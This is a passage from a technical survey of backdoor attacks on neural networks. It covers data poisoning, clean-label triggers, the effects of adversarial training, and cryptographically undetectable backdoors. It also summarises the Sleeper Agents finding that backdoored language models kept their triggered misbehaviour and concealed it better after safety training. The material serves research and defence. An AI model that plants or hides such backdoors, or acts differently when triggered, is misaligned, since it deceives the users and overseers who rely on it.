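Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out that if no change within the budget can alter a prediction, no trigger within that budget can either. Such a trigger's success rate therefore can't exceed the error rate under the strongest possible attack within the budget. In Manoj and Blum's adversarially trained networks, the test error under PGD was between 8% and 20%, and backdoor success stayed below it. PGD can miss some attacks, so this comparison is a consistency check rather than a proof.

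Adversarial training also works as a trigger search when the trigger fits within the perturbation budget. If a network starts to associate the faint X with the label 0, a PGD step on a clean 4 can raise the loss by adding the X. The resulting training example is a 4 with an X and the label 4, which contradicts the poisoned examples, where 4s with an X have the label 0. The network can't fit both, and there are far more clean images than poisoned ones.

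Manoj and Blum proved a version of this argument. Their learner is given the set of possible triggers and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training set. With enough data, and under a condition on the complexity of the problem, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or gets a training error high enough to justify rejecting the dataset. In their experiment, the training error under PGD rose from 9% without poison to 41% at a poison rate of 30%, so a defender who expected about 9% would have noticed.

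A bright patch outside the budget produces no such contradiction. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse a faint pattern that separates the classes by 0.01 per pixel. But if a patch changes its pixels by 0.5, the same budget can reduce that change only to 0.469, or 94% of its original size. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less likely to use the faint pattern but hardly affects how useful the patch is.

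The linear view predicts both MNIST results. Adversarial training should remove a trigger faint enough to fall within its perturbation budget, and it should make a network rely more on a bright patch, because it removes many of the other features that predict the label. Tao and colleagues found that patches can still fool unpoisoned ImageNet networks after adversarial training, which also fits the linear view.

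This prediction depends on the sticker being outside the budget, and another experiment by Weng and colleagues confirms that it was. They trained an MNIST network with interval bound propagation, which limits how far each internal value can move and so proves that small changes can't alter certain predictions. The network had such proofs for 84.1% of test images, yet the sticker worked on 92.4% of them, compared with 36.3% after ordinary training. The first two figures can both be true only if the sticker exceeds the budget that the proofs cover.

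### Visible features or large changes

Weng and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They plotted how strongly a prediction depended on each pixel and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can recognise. A sticker is such a feature, and poisoning makes it correlate strongly with the target label.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tried a trigger that removes the blue value from the pixels in a small square, which they regarded as a non-robust feature because it means little to people. Adversarial training still raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The linear view fits this result better because it depends on the size of the change rather than on how visible it is. Removing a blue value of 0.5 changes the pixel by sixteen times the training budget.

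The trade-off is also less strict than the main results suggest. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth a network's internal features raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6%, but accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. So a network can become easier to backdoor without becoming more robust. On MNIST, combining these layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under PGD and a backdoor success rate of 20.8%, barely higher than after ordinary training. In at least one case, therefore, a network was both robust and resistant to backdoors, even for a trigger outside the budget.

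### Varying the trigger and the budget

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the kind of trigger and the budget explain the disagreement. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 poisoned with four kinds of backdoor, using several kinds of adversarial training.

Gao and colleagues first reproduced the trade-off for a patch, a 3 × 3 checkerboard placed on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all correctly labelled. Backdoor success rose with the max norm budget, reaching 100% at 12/255, but dropped to nearly zero at 16/255. They concluded that the earlier finding was incomplete because it did not cover larger budgets.

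The linear calculation does not predict a drop this early. A change of 16/255 is only an eighth of the difference between mid-grey and white, so most of the checkerboard's effect should remain. The larger budget also reduced clean accuracy from about 80% to about 70%, so general damage to what the network learned may partly explain the early drop.

A trigger spread over the whole image behaved very differently. The Blended attack faintly overlaid a picture of Hello Kitty on 5% of the training images and gave those images false labels. Adversarial training with a budget of only 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. Random noise that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 56.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same contrast for adversarial examples: training on random noise gave almost no protection.

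The Hello Kitty trigger may have exceeded the budget. An overlay at 10% opacity, for example, would change a mid-grey pixel by up to 13/255. If the trigger did exceed the budget, the guarantee for triggers inside it would not apply, and the result would show that adversarial training can also protect against faint triggers somewhat larger than the perturbations it trains on.

Changing the kind of perturbation reversed the pattern. In spatial adversarial training, the attacker moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. This training cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, but the Hello Kitty trigger still worked about 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that small movements easily distort a patch. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that moving a trigger by two or three pixels could more than halve its success rate.

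Combining the two kinds of perturbation in training gave broader protection. On CIFAR-10, all seven backdoors tested had success rates below 6%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, one blended trigger still worked on 22.9% of images, and average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%.

An attack designed with this defence in mind succeeded on less than 3% of images after max norm training. That is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack succeeded on at most 48.7% of images against a network with no defence.

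Trigger type and budget therefore explain much of the original disagreement. False labels alone don't explain it, since Gao and colleagues found that max norm training also failed against a patch on falsely labelled images. A result from Weng and colleagues is harder to explain. They tested watermark triggers, which seem closer to the Hello Kitty overlay than to a patch, and adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 17.7% to 84.9% on MNIST and from 84.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that their watermarked images had correct labels, whereas the Hello Kitty images had false ones. Another is that the watermarks may have been stronger relative to the budget. Testing one overlay at several opacities, with both correct and false labels, would separate these explanations.

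### Why correct labels normally weaken a backdoor

A clean-label attack is weak under ordinary training because the network can recognise a poisoned aeroplane as an aeroplane without the trigger. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry measured this by stamping a pattern on correctly labelled images. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of ten target classes.

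They wanted the poisoned images to have correct labels because false ones are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to look for implausible labels in a training set with 100 poisoned images. Among the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least likely, more than 20 were poisoned, and people could see that their labels were wrong.

To strengthen the clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image using PGD against a separate network, keeping the change small enough for the label to look plausible. A network trained on these images could not easily classify them by their usual features, so it relied on the trigger.

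A linear score shows why this works. Suppose that the usual features of an aeroplane add 3 to the aeroplane score and the features of a ship subtract 3. If the attacker stamps the trigger on an ordinary aeroplane, the score is already positive without the trigger, so training tends to give the trigger little weight. If PGD first lowers the image's contribution from 3 to −2, the trigger has to add more than 2 for the network to get the label right. This is similar to test time, when the trigger has to overcome the features of a ship.

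With these perturbations, success rates rose substantially for almost every target class once the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of that class, or about 75 images in CIFAR-10. Blending each picture towards another class with an image generator, which made the original features vaguer, worked less well. Turner and colleagues argue that vague images contain no strong evidence against the target label, so the network never has to learn a trigger strong enough to outweigh such evidence. A little random noise helped the attack and a lot weakened it, which supports this view.

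This mechanism may also explain why adversarial training helped the sticker attacks of Weng and colleagues. Adversarial training perturbs the poisoned images along with the rest, which makes their correct labels harder to predict. Turner and colleagues did roughly the same to their poisoned images on purpose. A sticker whose changes exceed the perturbation budget remains in the image after training perturbs it. Neither group tested this explanation directly by leaving the poisoned images unperturbed while training adversarially on the rest.

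### Effects on backdoor defences

Adversarial training may also change how well other backdoor defences work. Weng and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method that removes training images with unusual internal features. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%, 81.6% of the removed images were poisoned when the poisoned images had false labels and training was ordinary, compared with 50.1% when they had correct labels and training was adversarial. Both the labels and the training method changed, so it is unclear which made the poisoned images harder to find. Correct labels could be enough, since a poisoned aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" has much in common with other aeroplanes.

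The same problem affects a more encouraging result. Neural Cleanse can repair a network by recovering a trigger and then training the network to ignore it. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after repair was 39.3% when the network had ordinary training with false labels, and 1.2% when it had adversarial training with correct labels. Weng and colleagues recommended combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse. The recovered pattern did look more like the real watermark in the adversarially trained network, which supports the recommendation, but a clean-label backdoor may just be easier to remove.

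### Repairing a network with its own adversarial examples

Mu and colleagues use adversarial training to repair a network that already has a backdoor. The defender runs an untargeted attack on the network, labels the resulting images correctly and fine-tunes the network on them. A second round of fine-tuning, on unaltered images, then restores clean accuracy. They reasoned that adversarial examples for a backdoored network have features similar to those of triggered images, so training on them with correct labels should break the link between the trigger and the target label.

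They compared this with plain fine-tuning, using the same clean images for both methods, about 5% as many as in the training set. Each cell in the table gives the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then the trigger's success rate.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.7% / 100% | 85.8% / 6.5% | 94.2% / 1.1% |
| Blend | 94.6% / 100% | 87.5% / 11.3% | 94.0% / 0.9% |
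| SIG | 94.8% / 99.0% | 87.3% / 4.1% | 93.4% / 1.4% |
| Input-Aware | 94.7% / 99.2% | 94.0% / 8.8% | 93.0% / 1.1% |
| WaNet | 94.2% / 99.5% | 93.4% / 12.8% | 94.3% / 0.5% |

The repair works against these triggers, but plain fine-tuning already removed most of their effect on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial examples made a bigger difference on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. On traffic signs, the Blend trigger still worked on 40.1% of images after plain fine-tuning, compared with 1.7% after the adversarial method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the BadNets patch still worked on 99.3% of images after plain fine-tuning and 1.7% after the adversarial method.

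Some of this gap may come from differences in training settings. For three of the five CIFAR-10 backdoors, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. The adversarial method lowered it by less than two, even though its last step is also fine-tuning on the same clean images. A better control would be to fine-tune the backdoored network on adversarial examples made for a different, clean network. If that removed the backdoor just as well, the repair would not depend on a resemblance between the backdoored network's own adversarial examples and the trigger.

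These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, but the training data differed. Weng and colleagues trained on data that contained the trigger, so every pass through the data reinforced it, whereas the repair experiments used clean images. When Mu and colleagues instead took their fine-tuning images from the poisoned training set, the BadNets trigger still worked on 11.3% of CIFAR-10 images after repair, compared with 1.1% after fine-tuning on clean images.

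To reduce the remaining poison, they compared how the original and repaired networks scored each training image. The two networks should mostly agree on clean images and disagree on poisoned ones, so the defender can keep the images they agree on and repeat the repair. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* added a second filter and trained the network to unlearn the images identified as poisoned. This lowered the success rate of the BadNets trigger to 1.4% without a clean dataset.

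### Whether the repaired network is still vulnerable

Removing a backdoor does not by itself make a network robust, since ordinary networks without backdoors are also vulnerable to PGD. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples could both remove the backdoor and improve robustness, because it amounts to brief adversarial training. In 2022, Mu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy and trigger success. The 2024 extension also measured accuracy under PGD and reports that it increased over repeated rounds of repair. It increased much more with the new method, which averages the weights of successive repaired networks, than with the original one, and the extension presents this defence against adversarial attacks as an advantage over the earlier version. The same procedure can therefore reduce both weaknesses, though trigger success fell quickly in the early rounds while robustness increased more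 gradually.

### Triggers that a clean network already responds to

Attackers can also combine the two methods. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies triggers by their effect on a network trained on clean data. A positive trigger moves an image towards the target label, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one has no effect. Most published triggers, such as a checkerboard in the corner, are neutral.

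Their attack uses positive triggers. The attacker trains a network on clean data and runs targeted PGD against it, with a max-norm limit of 0.05, to push each selected image towards a chosen label. The attacker then adds the altered images to the training set with that label. After a victim trains a new network on this set, the attacker can use the original clean network to compute a trigger for any image and any label.

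Without poisoning, these triggers are ordinary adversarial examples that the attacker hopes will transfer from one network to another. Huang and colleagues report that the triggers have a low success rate on their own, and that poisoning raises it considerably without reducing clean accuracy. The attack therefore turns a weak shared vulnerability into a reliable one, much as happens with the "inherent" triggers used in model merging.

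In the ridge regression example, the weight along a trigger direction depended on c + α, where c came from the clean data and α from the poison. A neutral trigger starts with c close to zero. A positive trigger starts with a c that already helps the attack, so the poison needs to add less. With a negative trigger, c works against the attack, and α has to offset it. Huang and colleagues also tried negative triggers and found them a poor choice.

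Huang and colleagues use the PGD perturbation itself as the trigger, whereas the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues used a perturbation to hide an image's normal features so that the network would learn a separate patch. Because Huang and colleagues' trigger stays within a max norm of 0.05, it could not, unlike a patch, change any prediction that was truly robust to perturbations of that size.

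In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) developed an attack that optimises an input perturbation and a poisoned model together. They found that a small change to either one makes the other much more effective.

A linear model shows where such reinforcement can come from. If poisoning changes the weights by Δw, a perturbation δ moves the score by

(w + Δw)·δ = w·δ + Δw·δ.

The first term is what an adversarial example achieves on the unpoisoned model. The last term is the product of the two changes, so doubling both makes it four times as large. Suppose the weight along some direction is 0.5 and the output must shift by 2 to change an image's label. The perturbation must have a length of 4. If poisoning raises the weight to 1, a length of 2 is enough. The attacker can therefore make a larger change to the model and a less visible change to the input, or the reverse, and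 the two pure attacks are the ends of that range.

### Adversarial training of backdoored language models

For language models, adversarial training means searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. There is no max norm for text, so the search covers whatever prompts the testers or their software can produce. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tried this on models they had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The search found other prompts that set off the behaviour, and training on these stopped the models from misbehaving on them. But the models still misbehaved when the prompt contained the real trigger. Training had taught them to distinguish prompts with the trigger more precisely from similar prompts without it, which made the backdoor harder to find.

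This resembles the results for bright patches in image networks. In both cases, the search during training did not include the planted trigger, so no training example contradicted it. The backdoors may still persist for different reasons, because a language model can learn an exact condition for its behaviour, while the linear account of patches depends only on the size of a change.

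## Backdoors that provably escape detection

People searching for a planted trigger can miss it because they look in the wrong place or because finding it would take more computation than anyone has. Cryptographers have built backdoors that hide in the second way, and these are the strongest evidence that a backdoor can differ from an accidental weakness. Anyone with a network's weights can use gradient methods to look for its ordinary adversarial examples, whereas a cryptographic backdoor is designed to be easy to exploit with a secret key and infeasible to exploit without it.

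### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing two procedures. An honest training algorithm returns a classifier. A backdoor algorithm returns a classifier and a key, which lets its holder change an input into a nearby one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no test can determine which procedure produced a given classifier.

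A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The weights may contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

With statistical undetectability, even unlimited computing time hardly helps a tester, because the two procedures produce nearly the same probability distribution over networks. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it is 0.1, a tester who sees one network, equally likely to come from either procedure, identifies its origin correctly at most 55% of the time.

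The tester's access matters too. The terms black-box (queries only) and white-box (all the weights) describe the defender here, rather than the attacker.

### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues began with a simple checksum. The planter divides the input values into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. Each bit sets whether the number of non-negative values in one group must be odd or even. An added circuit checks the groups and, if they all match, determines the network's output. For any given input, a randomly chosen string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the string can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. However, a user who inspects the network can read the string from it.

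A digital signature removes this flaw. The owner of a private signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the input as a message w, one bit y and a string σ. The backdoored model outputs

(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

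where h is the original model. To attack, the planter chooses y, signs the message and writes the signature into the input. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 150,528 values, and no value would change by more than one brightness step.

The construction works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert). Black-box testers cannot detect the backdoor, and even someone who has the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ. But the signature checker is visible in the weights, so the backdoor can be detected with white-box access. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help an observer make a new one.

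The network responds to this trigger through a logical check, not a dot product. Each signature depends on the rest of the input, so there is no fixed δ. An input with 511 of the 512 signature bits correct does not activate the backdoor, whereas a linear model would respond to a nearly complete trigger with nearly the full shift. The checker also contributes nothing to the gradient around an ordinary image, so PGD cannot use the gradient to find the trigger.

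The backdoor tends to survive fine-tuning because gradient descent doesn't change the checker's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a more extreme result, in which gradient descent can't change any of the network's weights. Taking the majority vote of three copies of a network gives the same function as the original, but changing any single weight alters at most one vote and so can't change the output. Every gradient is therefore zero. A user who tried to train such a network on a new task would notice that it didn't learn, whereas adding only the signature checker leaves the rest of the network trainable.

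### A secret direction with a periodic response

To defeat white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, an older learning method. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) ).

Training draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ uniformly, keeps both fixed, and fits only the weights wᵢ. The planter instead picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. The attack adds k to the input:

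gᵢ·(x + k) = gᵢ·x + gᵢ·k.

This shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The whole score and the label therefore change sign too, provided the original score was not too close to zero.

The trigger k is a fixed δ that acts through dot products, as in the linear explanation, but the model's response to it is periodic. Adding k twice shifts every angle by whole turns and restores the original label, and subtracting k flips the label just as adding it does. In a linear model, adding k twice would double the effect, and subtracting it would push the score the other way.

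The altered vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to k. If k changes 100 input values, its length is 20, so the dot products gᵢ·k have a standard deviation of about 20, while the layers are one unit apart on that scale. Anyone who knew k could easily see the layers, but telling these vectors from ordinary random ones without k amounts to solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would let a quantum computer efficiently solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that such problems are hard.

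Under that assumption, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses, so a defence that looks for poisoned images will find none.

Anyone who has one triggered input and its original can recover this construction's key by subtraction. Proving that the backdoor is undetectable also doesn't show that the key gives its holder any exclusive power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The length of k may explain this, since a random step of length 20 changes each gᵢ·x by many whole turns, which scrambles the cosines and would probably flip the label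 about half the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The attacker gives the weights slightly more variance along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of this direction to the network's input widens the spread of the values that reach the units. Because ReLU units set negative values to zero, a wider spread raises their average output. The trigger again acts through dot products, and each unit's response is piecewise linear.

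### A classifier that only looks robust

Suppose a training algorithm always returns classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone plants an undetectable backdoor in one of them, they can compute an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one. With the signature construction, nobody else can find *any* adversarial example, but the backdoor stays hidden only if testers can do no more than query the classifier. Accuracy under PGD would be as high as for the robust original, because it measures only the errors that PGD finds.

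A white-box undetectable backdoor would also rule out efficient proofs of robustness. A backdoored network can have no valid proof, because every input has an adversarial example within the budget. An efficient method that could certify honest networks would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability.

Conversely, if an efficient method can certify the networks that a training algorithm produces, no white-box undetectable backdoor for that algorithm can work on every input within the certified budget. Goldwasser and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to doubt existing proofs, such as those for the MNIST network that Weng and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation.

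Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that, for inputs with d values, their triggers have a size of about d^ε for a small ε, far smaller than the √d of natural adversarial perturbations. But √d comes from a geometric argument that covers any non-trivial classifier, and much smaller changes can fool trained networks. The changes that fooled AlexNet had a 2-norm of about 2.5 for an image with 150,000 values, where √d is about 390. The key's secrecy is a much better reason than the trigger's size to distinguish these backdoors from adversarial examples.

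### A linear trigger hidden in a trained network

A backdoor can escape detection without the strong non-linearity of periodic functions or signature checkers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, Sparse Backdoor, which edits only the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier.

The planter picks a secret set of k features and optimises a small, fixed image perturbation that raises them in the unmodified earlier layers. The average rise defines a direction s of length 1 with k non-zero entries. The planter then changes the weight vector w of selected neurons to

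w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise on every entry and ξ is a random number. If the trigger moves the features by β along s, the added term ξs shifts the neuron's input by ξβ. Neurons with a large positive ξ pass the signal to a new secret direction in the next layer, and the last layer gives the largest positive ξ to the target label.

This is close to the linear account of a backdoor, because the trigger acts through a dot product and the signal grows in proportion to β wherever the ReLU units stay active. The planter also finds the trigger as a test-time attacker would, by attacking a fixed part of the network, and then edits the later weights to respond to it.

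Detecting the spike ξs in the noise η is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of telling random noise from noise with slightly more variance along an unknown direction that has only k non-zero entries. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm solves this problem when k is at most about the square root of the number of features and the extra variance is small enough.

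The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network that has had the same kind of noise added, rather than with an ordinary trained network. Choudhary and colleagues justify this by requiring the original network's confidence margin to be large enough that the noise never changes its answer. The noisy network then computes the same function as the original, so a detector that flagged it would be raising a false alarm. Ordinary images satisfy this condition more easily than images near a decision boundary. The theorem does not prevent a cautious user from rejecting every model with signs of added noise and accepting the false alarms.

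The experiments covered a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.5%, 93.5% and 99.6% of images respectively. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, were right 56% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the original model's accuracy would notice a loss at the upper end of that range. Part of the loss may come from the limited width of real networks. The attack requires clean images to have only a small component along s. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this component is typically √(k/d) of the features' length, which is about a fifth for a ResNet-18 with 512 features and k = 22. The security guarantee also describes what happens as layers grow ever wider, and it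 gives no figure for a width of 512.

### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) dropped the limit on the tester's computing time. Their backdoor also lets its holder find invariance-based adversarial examples, which are the opposite of the usual kind: two inputs differ substantially, but the network gives them almost the same output.

The first layer of their network multiplies the input by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A. The planter first picks a key z whose entries are all +1 or −1. For each row of A, the planter draws a random vector and adjusts its component along z until the row's dot product with z is almost zero. Then

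A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x. The trigger acts through dot products, and the first layer is exactly linear. But while a test-time attacker on a linear model wants w·δ to be as large as possible, this planter wants every such product to vanish.

If inputs could be any real numbers, nobody would need the key. The matrix A has more columns than rows, so anyone could use linear algebra to find a vector that it sends exactly to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore require whole-number inputs from a limited range, such as 8-bit pixel values. Finding a suitable whole-number vector is as hard as the lattice problems behind modern cryptography. They also require the later layers to preserve distances within fixed factors, so that nobody can find a collision in those layers instead.

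The theorem bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks by roughly √(m/n). The backdoor's strength is how many times closer the planter can bring two outputs than anyone else can. This ratio grows in proportion to 2^(n/m) divided by both √(nm) and a factor for the distortion in later layers.

An efficient test can find the small remaining difference. Planting the key removes almost all the variance along z, so the squared entries of A add up to slightly less than they should. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the expected sum is 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the key lowers it by about 100. That is almost impossible to detect in one network, but an auditor with about 1,800 independently generated networks from the same supplier would see an average shortfall of three standard errors.

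In tests on single matrices with n = 100, the planted key gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best result from three search algorithms. These keys were far stronger than those the theorem covers. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the matrices may therefore no longer be statistically undetectable, but consider it plausible that they remain computationally undetectable.

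They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST that turns each picture into a vector, and a linear classifier on those vectors was about 89% accurate. The vector for the planter's altered picture of a boot was much closer to the original's vector than another boot's was. But with n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 450, so the theorem does not guarantee an advantage at this size.

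The practical harm is also less clear than with a change of label. Adding z changes each pixel by one brightness step, which nobody would see, so a good network *should* give the same output. In their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues enlarged z until the change was visible. Even then, the second picture is only a noisy version of x, and the holder of the key cannot choose what it shows. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open question.

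### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's output over many copies of the input with random noise added. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖₂.

This holds for every h, even one built maliciously, so neither a trigger nor an adversarial perturbation much shorter than σ can change the averaged output much.

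The proof that the averaged model is still accurate also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a region and that the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d.

On images, these bounds cover only very small triggers if the added error is to stay small. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the true answer is −1 for some images and +1 for others. No two images are more than √d apart, so L is at least 2/√d and the bound on the added error is at least 4σ. Keeping that bound below 0.1 requires σ below 0.025. The guarantee that a trigger changes the output by less than 1 then covers only triggers shorter than 0.0065, which is less than a change of two brightness steps in a single pixel.

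A defender can still choose a larger σ and measure the accuracy directly, because the limit on the trigger's effect holds whether or not the data meet those conditions. But a planter who knows σ can use a longer trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let a signature survive moderate noise.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes repairs that rely on other conditions on the task. A defender can sometimes work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on random ones. If the true function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the defender can query the model on x + r and r instead of x. If r is suitably random, neither query is likely to contain the trigger. Linearity helps the defender here, but it has to be a property of the task rather than of the network.

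A user can also try to prevent a supplier from planting a backdoor. The supplier can prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the Fourier backdoor would pass that check, so the user must also supply the random numbers or verify that they are random. This defense works when the supplier provides only computing power, but much less well when it also decides how to train the model.

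### Watermarks and attacks that transfer

An honest trainer can use the same kind of secret to prove ownership. In Bogdanov and colleagues' scheme, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can run the network on z and on an all-zero input. If the outputs are nearly identical, whoever revealed z must have known the key, which nobody else could feasibly have computed from the weights.

Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied how such watermarks relate to defences against adversarial examples. They modelled both as exchanges between two parties with limited computing time, and proved that almost every classification task allows at least one of them. The exceptions have a "transferable attack", an efficient way to generate inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every efficient defender. They constructed such a task using homomorphic encryption, which allows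 computation on encrypted data, and proved that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic tool.

In the linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning similar weights. In the encrypted task, an attack instead transfers because the correct answer is too hard for any defender to compute, whatever weights its model has learned. The result shows that such tasks exist, but not that image recognition is one of them.

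### Which networks the proofs cover

The constructions differ in how closely their networks resemble those that people use.

| Construction | Response to the trigger | Detection that the proof rules out | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Logical check | Efficient tests that use only queries | Any network, with a signature checker added |
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Dot product, then a periodic function | Efficient tests with all the weights | One hidden layer of random cosine units |
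| Random ReLU units (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Dot product, then ReLU | Efficient tests with all the weights | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| Invariance key (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Dot products close to zero | All tests, except for a small advantage | A fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs and no later layer that reduces the dimension |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | Dot product, passed on through ReLU layers | Efficient tests with all the weights, relative to a noisy clean network | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers |

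Of the white-box results, only Sparse Backdoor applies to networks trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions exclude even an ordinary ten-class classifier, because its last layer reduces many features to ten scores. None of the five proofs covers data poisoning, which produced most of the backdoors researchers have measured. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned networks would usually not meet their definition, since existing methods can often find traces of poisoning in a network's internal features.

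For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues obtained white-box undetectability with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making programs unreadable. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the honest models they compare against must also contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee for transformers, that no efficient attacker can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with all the weights. Its construction builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights. Because it does not achieve full white-box undetectability, an inspector might discover that a backdoor exists but be unable to find out what it does.
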